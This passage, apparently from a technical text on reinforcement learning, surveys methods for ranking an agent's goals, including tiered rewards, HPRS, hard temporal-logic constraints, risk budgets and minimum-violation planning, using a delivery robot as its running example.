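Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Tiered Reward*, study tasks in which an agent should reach good states and avoid bad ones. They prefer policies that reach good states sooner and with higher probability, and that stay out of bad states for longer. Their method sorts states into tiers and gives better tiers higher rewards. They prove that in any environment the resulting policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better in one of these respects without being worse in another. They report fast learning in several test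 environments.

The delivery robot shows why such a guarantee is possible. Let A(t) be the probability that the robot has reached the room by step t, and D(t) the probability that it has fallen down the stairs by then. With a reward of 1 for arrival and a penalty of C for a fall, the expected return is

(1 − γ) × Σ γ^t (A(t) − C × D(t)).

This rises with every A(t) and falls with every D(t). So a policy that is at least as good as another at every step, and better at some step, has a higher return, and the agent will never choose the worse one.

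If every step also carries a penalty of 1, the return decreases as D(t) increases only if C is above 100 (at γ = 0.99). This is the same threshold that kept the robot from driving into the stairwell to escape its step penalties. Correct spacing between the tiers prevents this kind of failure in every building.

But the guarantee does not resolve the conflict between speed and safety. In the two-route example, the robot reaches the room sooner by the short route, but it is more likely to reach it by the safe route, where it never falls. Both routes are Pareto-optimal, and the size of the penalty still determines which one the robot takes.

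### Safety, then the target, then comfort

*HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar et al., 2025) ranks requirements by class. Safety comes first, then the target, which is what the agent is there to achieve, and then comfort. The agent should satisfy comfort requirements as often as possible without compromising the other two.

The paper's main example is a car that must complete a lap of a walled track. It has one safety requirement (no collisions), one target (finishing the lap within a time limit) and five comfort requirements, which cover its position on the track, minimum and maximum speeds, steering angle and smoothness of control. These can conflict. A car that always keeps above its minimum speed and never steers sharply can't take a tight bend, so it hits the wall. Whether this conflict arises depends on the track. When it does, the car should slow down or steer more sharply, because safety ranks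 above comfort.

HPRS combines the requirements by multiplication. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a version that handles safety as a separate constraint. Each remaining requirement has a score, and the method multiplies that score by the scores of all more important requirements before adding up the results. With a target score t and a single comfort score c, the total is

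t + t × c.

A parked car with perfectly smooth controls might have t = 0 and c = 1. A plain sum would give it a score of 1, but this formula gives it 0, so comfort adds nothing to the score until the car makes progress.

The formula does not strictly prioritize the more important target, though. A state with t = 0.5 and c = 1 scores 1.0, while one with t = 0.9 and c = 0 scores 0.9, even though the second state is closer to that target.

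This total is the potential in potential-based shaping, which can't change which policies are optimal. Its priorities therefore guide learning but don't define the best policy. If the underlying reward depends only on safety and the target, a policy that drives comfortably and one that jerks the wheel can both be optimal, and the shaping only makes the agent more likely to learn the comfortable one.

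Berducci and colleagues tested HPRS on eight simulated tasks, including a lunar lander, several walking robots and two driving scenarios. They report that it learned faster than other methods and scored better on a measure that follows the same ranking of requirements. That measure suits HPRS, which is built around the ranking. In other tests, agents benefited from comfort requirements that were compatible with safety and the target, and ignored those that conflicted with them. The learned policies also worked on small F1TENTH racing cars. These results support HPRS as a practical way to avoid tuning many weights by hand.

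Berducci and colleagues argue that their ranking of outcomes is unambiguous, since a crash is worse than an unfinished lap, and an unfinished lap is worse than a finished one. But when outcomes are uncertain, a designer can't tell from this ranking alone whether a 95% chance of finishing and a 5% chance of crashing is better than a guaranteed unfinished lap.

### Maximising reward under a hard temporal goal

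In *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) put a temporal logic goal strictly above reward. The agent must meet the goal with probability 1, and it maximises discounted reward among policies that do. An earlier example showed that there may be no best policy of this kind. A robot that receives a reward of 1 per step on its dock, but must eventually leave for the room, can always increase its total reward by leaving one step later.

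Zeitler and colleagues prove that the agent can nevertheless come as close to the best return as the designer likes. If the environment is known, an algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time:

1. It keeps only the states from which the agent can still be certain of meeting the goal, and the actions that never lead out of them.
2. Within these, it finds the policy with the highest reward and a policy that is certain to meet the goal.
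3. The agent follows the high-reward policy for k steps and then switches to the other one.

By switching, the agent loses only the rewards after step k, which discounting makes small. At γ = 0.99, the robot on its dock can come within 1 of the maximum return of 100 by leaving after 459 steps. It can also do this without counting steps, by leaving with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 at each step. It is then certain to leave eventually, after about 10,000 steps on average.

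Zeitler and colleagues handle unknown environments by giving a large penalty if the goal has not been met by the end of the episode. They tested this on simulated aircraft that follow a leader and earn a reward of 1 for each step on which they use an experimental controller. In the first two scenarios, one aircraft had to reach a target region, and the second scenario added obstacles. In the third, two aircraft had to keep visiting the same region without coming too close to each other. The table lists the percentage of the maximum reward, then the percentage of episodes in which the aircraft met the goal safely.

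| Method | One aircraft | With obstacles | Two aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, safety penalty only | 78.4; 2 | 94.3; 20 | 99.2; 0 |
| PPO, safety and goal penalties | 53.1; 100 | 89.2; 100 | 59.4; 100 |
| Soft actor-critic, both penalties | 48.7; 100 | 92.8; 100 | 100; 0 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 40.5; 100 | 24.3; 0 | 22.6; 12 |

With both penalties, PPO met the goal in every scenario but lost a large share of the reward in two of them. Soft actor-critic, another standard learning algorithm, was trained with the same penalties, but in the third scenario it never sent either aircraft towards the target. Constrained policy optimisation sent both aircraft in together, which sometimes succeeded and otherwise broke the safety rule, though it had only about a quarter as much training as the others. The table shows the best policy from each method, so a typical training run could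 do worse.

A large penalty can also make an agent neglect its lower-priority goal. In a further test, a satellite had to reach a new orbit with as little thrust as possible. The best policy used 57% more energy than the theoretical minimum when no other satellite was in the way, and 37% more when one was. Zeitler and colleagues suggest that the penalty for missing the orbit may have been so much larger than the penalty for using thrust that the agent learned little about saving energy.

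The method doesn't resolve a conflict over risk. If the only route to the room has a 5% chance of a fall, no policy is certain to meet F *room* ∧ G ¬*stairs*, and the algorithm for known environments reports that no suitable policy exists. This is more informative than silently choosing one goal, but the designer still has to decide what the robot should do.

### A recurring goal and a reward earned elsewhere

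Kazemi and colleagues study the same kind of priority with average reward. The agent must first maximise its probability of meeting an absolute liveness goal, and then maximise its average reward. In their example, the goal is G F *a*, and the agent earns 1 per step only while it stays in a state without the label *a*.

For the delivery robot, *a* could be *room*, with a reward of 1 for every step it stays on a dock next door. If the robot repeatedly stays on the dock for k steps and then goes into the room and back, it earns nothing on those two moves. Its average reward is

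k/(k + 2).

The average is 0.8 for k = 8 and 0.99 for k = 198. Any policy with finite memory that is certain to keep returning to the room must spend some fixed fraction of its time there, so its average stays below 1.

A robot with unlimited memory can reach an average of exactly 1 and still meet the goal. It stays on the dock for one step before its first visit to the room, two before its second, three before its third, and so on. It visits the room infinitely often, but the share of its time spent on visits shrinks toward zero. It needs unlimited memory because it must count waits that grow without limit.

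Kazemi and colleagues found a way to learn a finite policy that is nearly as good. Their reward machine has two layers, each containing a copy of the automaton for the goal:

1. In the first layer, the agent receives its ordinary reward. At each step, there is a small probability β that the machine moves to the second layer.
2. In the second layer, the machine subtracts enough from every reward to make it lower than the worst reward in the first layer. The agent returns to the first layer when it makes an accepting transition, which here means visiting the room.
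3. The agent can also reset the automaton or return directly to the first layer, but each of these actions carries a large penalty.

The robot therefore spends most of its time earning reward on the dock, and β determines how often it has to show that it can still reach the room. Kazemi and colleagues prove that for any tolerance ε, a small enough β and large enough reset penalties produce a policy that meets the goal with the highest possible probability and earns within ε of the best average reward. As in their single-goal method, the designer can't calculate suitable values without knowing the environment.

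They also make this finite policy exactly optimal by letting β shrink towards zero as the robot runs. Their theorem allows any sequence that tends to zero, but this is too broad. If β is 1/i² at step i, the expected total number of visits to the room is less than 2. With probability 1, the visits eventually stop, and the robot can then stay on the dock forever, which violates G F *room*. β must shrink slowly enough that the sum of its values is infinite, as with 1/i.

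In seven test problems, the learned policies all met the liveness goal with probability 1. Their average reward was within 0.004 of the best possible value in six problems and 0.1 below it in the seventh. The tests confirm that the method works in environments with up to 28 states, but they don't show whether it scales to larger ones.

Like the single-goal method, this one assumes a communicating environment, meaning that the robot can get from any state to any other. Under this assumption, the robot never has to weigh a small improvement in its probability of meeting the goal against a large reward. The assumption fails if the robot can fall down the stairs and be unable to recover.

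### For and against strict priority

The main argument for strict priority is that the designer doesn't have to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. A rule such as "avoid the stairs first, then deliver" ranks the goals the same way in every building, however long the routes are. It is also easier for others to understand and dispute than a penalty of 6.3. Under strict priority, no number of small gains on a less important goal can outweigh a more important one, so a long, comfortable drive can't make up for a collision.

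The main argument against strict priority is that even the smallest risk can rule out every achievement. Suppose the robot is perfectly safe on its dock but has a one-in-a-billion chance of falling down the stairs on each trip. If G ¬*stairs* has strict priority, staying on the dock is better than any trip, and the robot never delivers anything. Putting F *room* first leads to the opposite extreme. If the robot's only route reaches the room once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise ends in a fall, the robot takes it, because a probability of 0.001 is better than 0.

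Strict priority can also have no effect. If even a parked robot has a tiny chance at every step of being knocked down the stairs, every policy satisfies G ¬*stairs* with probability 0, so all policies tie. The robot then chooses between them only by deliveries, however dangerous the route.

Relying on exact ties also causes a practical problem. A learning agent has only estimates of the probabilities, and two estimates are almost never equal. If one route has an estimated risk of 0.00101 and another 0.00102, the agent picks the first, even if that route takes ten times as long and the difference is only sampling error.

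The indifference test that Knox and colleagues use depends on the continuity axiom of utility theory. Under this axiom, if success is better than staying parked and staying parked is better than a crash, then at some probability of success, a gamble between success and a crash is exactly as good as staying parked. Strict priority for safety violates the axiom because no probability of success below 1 is high enough. For the same reason, no finite penalty can express strict priority in every environment. Drivers seem to accept the axiom in practice. As Knox and colleagues note, they sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather but otherwise accept some risk of a collision.

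These arguments support strict priority when the agent can meet the higher goal with certainty, or when the lower goal concerns only comfort. When some risk is unavoidable and the lower goal is the agent's whole purpose, the designer needs a rule that permits limited risk.

### Risk budgets

A risk budget is the highest probability of a violation that the designer will accept. The agent maximises its reward within this limit. A cost limit works the same way if it counts each run with a violation once. A one-in-a-billion risk then no longer prevents a delivery.

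However, a risk budget still lets the agent take avoidable risks. With a budget of 5% in the two-route example, the robot takes the short route even when the safe one is open, because the short route has the higher return and its risk is within the limit. A designer who wants the robot to take risks only when necessary can instead have it minimise the risk of a crash while keeping the probability of arrival at or above 0.9. The robot then takes the safe route whenever it is open. If the safe route is closed, the robot attempts the short one in about 95% of runs, which is just enough to arrive in 90%.

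| Rule | Safe route open | Safe route closed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 | Short route | Short route |
| Penalty of 10 | Safe route | Short route |
| Penalty of 25 | Safe route | Stand still |
| Avoiding a crash has strict priority | Safe route | Stand still |
| Probability of arrival has strict priority | Safe route | Short route |
| Highest return with at most 5% risk | Short route | Short route |
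| Lowest risk with at least 90% arrival | Safe route | Short route in 95% of runs |

The designer also has to state what period the budget covers. A budget of 0.1% per trip allows a 63% chance of at least one fall over 1,000 independent trips. A fixed budget may also be impossible to meet on any route. If every route in a building has a risk of at least 4%, a robot with a 1% budget has to stay on its dock.

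A tolerance adapts better to the building. The robot first finds the lowest risk at which it can achieve a required probability of arrival. It then chooses the fastest policy that meets this requirement and has a risk within, say, one percentage point of the lowest. This keeps the order of priorities but prevents tiny differences in risk from outweighing large differences in speed. Someone still has to choose the tolerance and justify it.

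### Minimum-violation planning

When an agent can't follow all its rules, minimum-violation planning looks for the plan that breaks them least. The designer ranks the rules and defines a measure of violation for each, such as the number of steps on which the agent breaks it. The planner first minimises violations of the most important rule. Among the plans that tie, it minimises violations of the next rule, and so on.

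Suppose the room is 90 moves away and has its own charger, and the designer ranks avoiding the stairs first, delivering the parcel second and keeping the battery above 20% third. The robot can't deliver the parcel without breaking the battery rule. The planner chooses the 90-move route, on which the battery is at or below 20% for the last 11 steps, counting the arrival. A 95-move route would increase this to 16 steps, and an 85-move route would reduce it to 6 but take the robot through the stairwell. If the battery rule ranked above delivery, the robot would stay on its dock.

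Such rankings suit autonomous driving, where a car may have to consider more than 200 rules, according to Berducci and colleagues. They describe a related formalism called rulebooks, which evaluates a planner's behaviour against a hierarchy of requirements. They add that more recent planning methods for ranked requirements assume perfect knowledge of how the environment behaves, which a learning agent doesn't have.

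How the designer measures a violation can matter as much as how the goals are ranked. If the designer counts steps with a low battery, a plan with 11 steps at 19% charge is worse than one with 10 steps at 1%. If the designer uses the lowest charge instead, the plan that drops to 1% is much worse. For the stairs, the better measure is whether the robot fell at all.

Counting violations works for safety goals but not for F *room* or G F *room*, which no single step violates. To include a delivery in the ranking during a run, the designer must give it a deadline. The planner can then compare how many steps late the robot is with how many steps its battery has been low.
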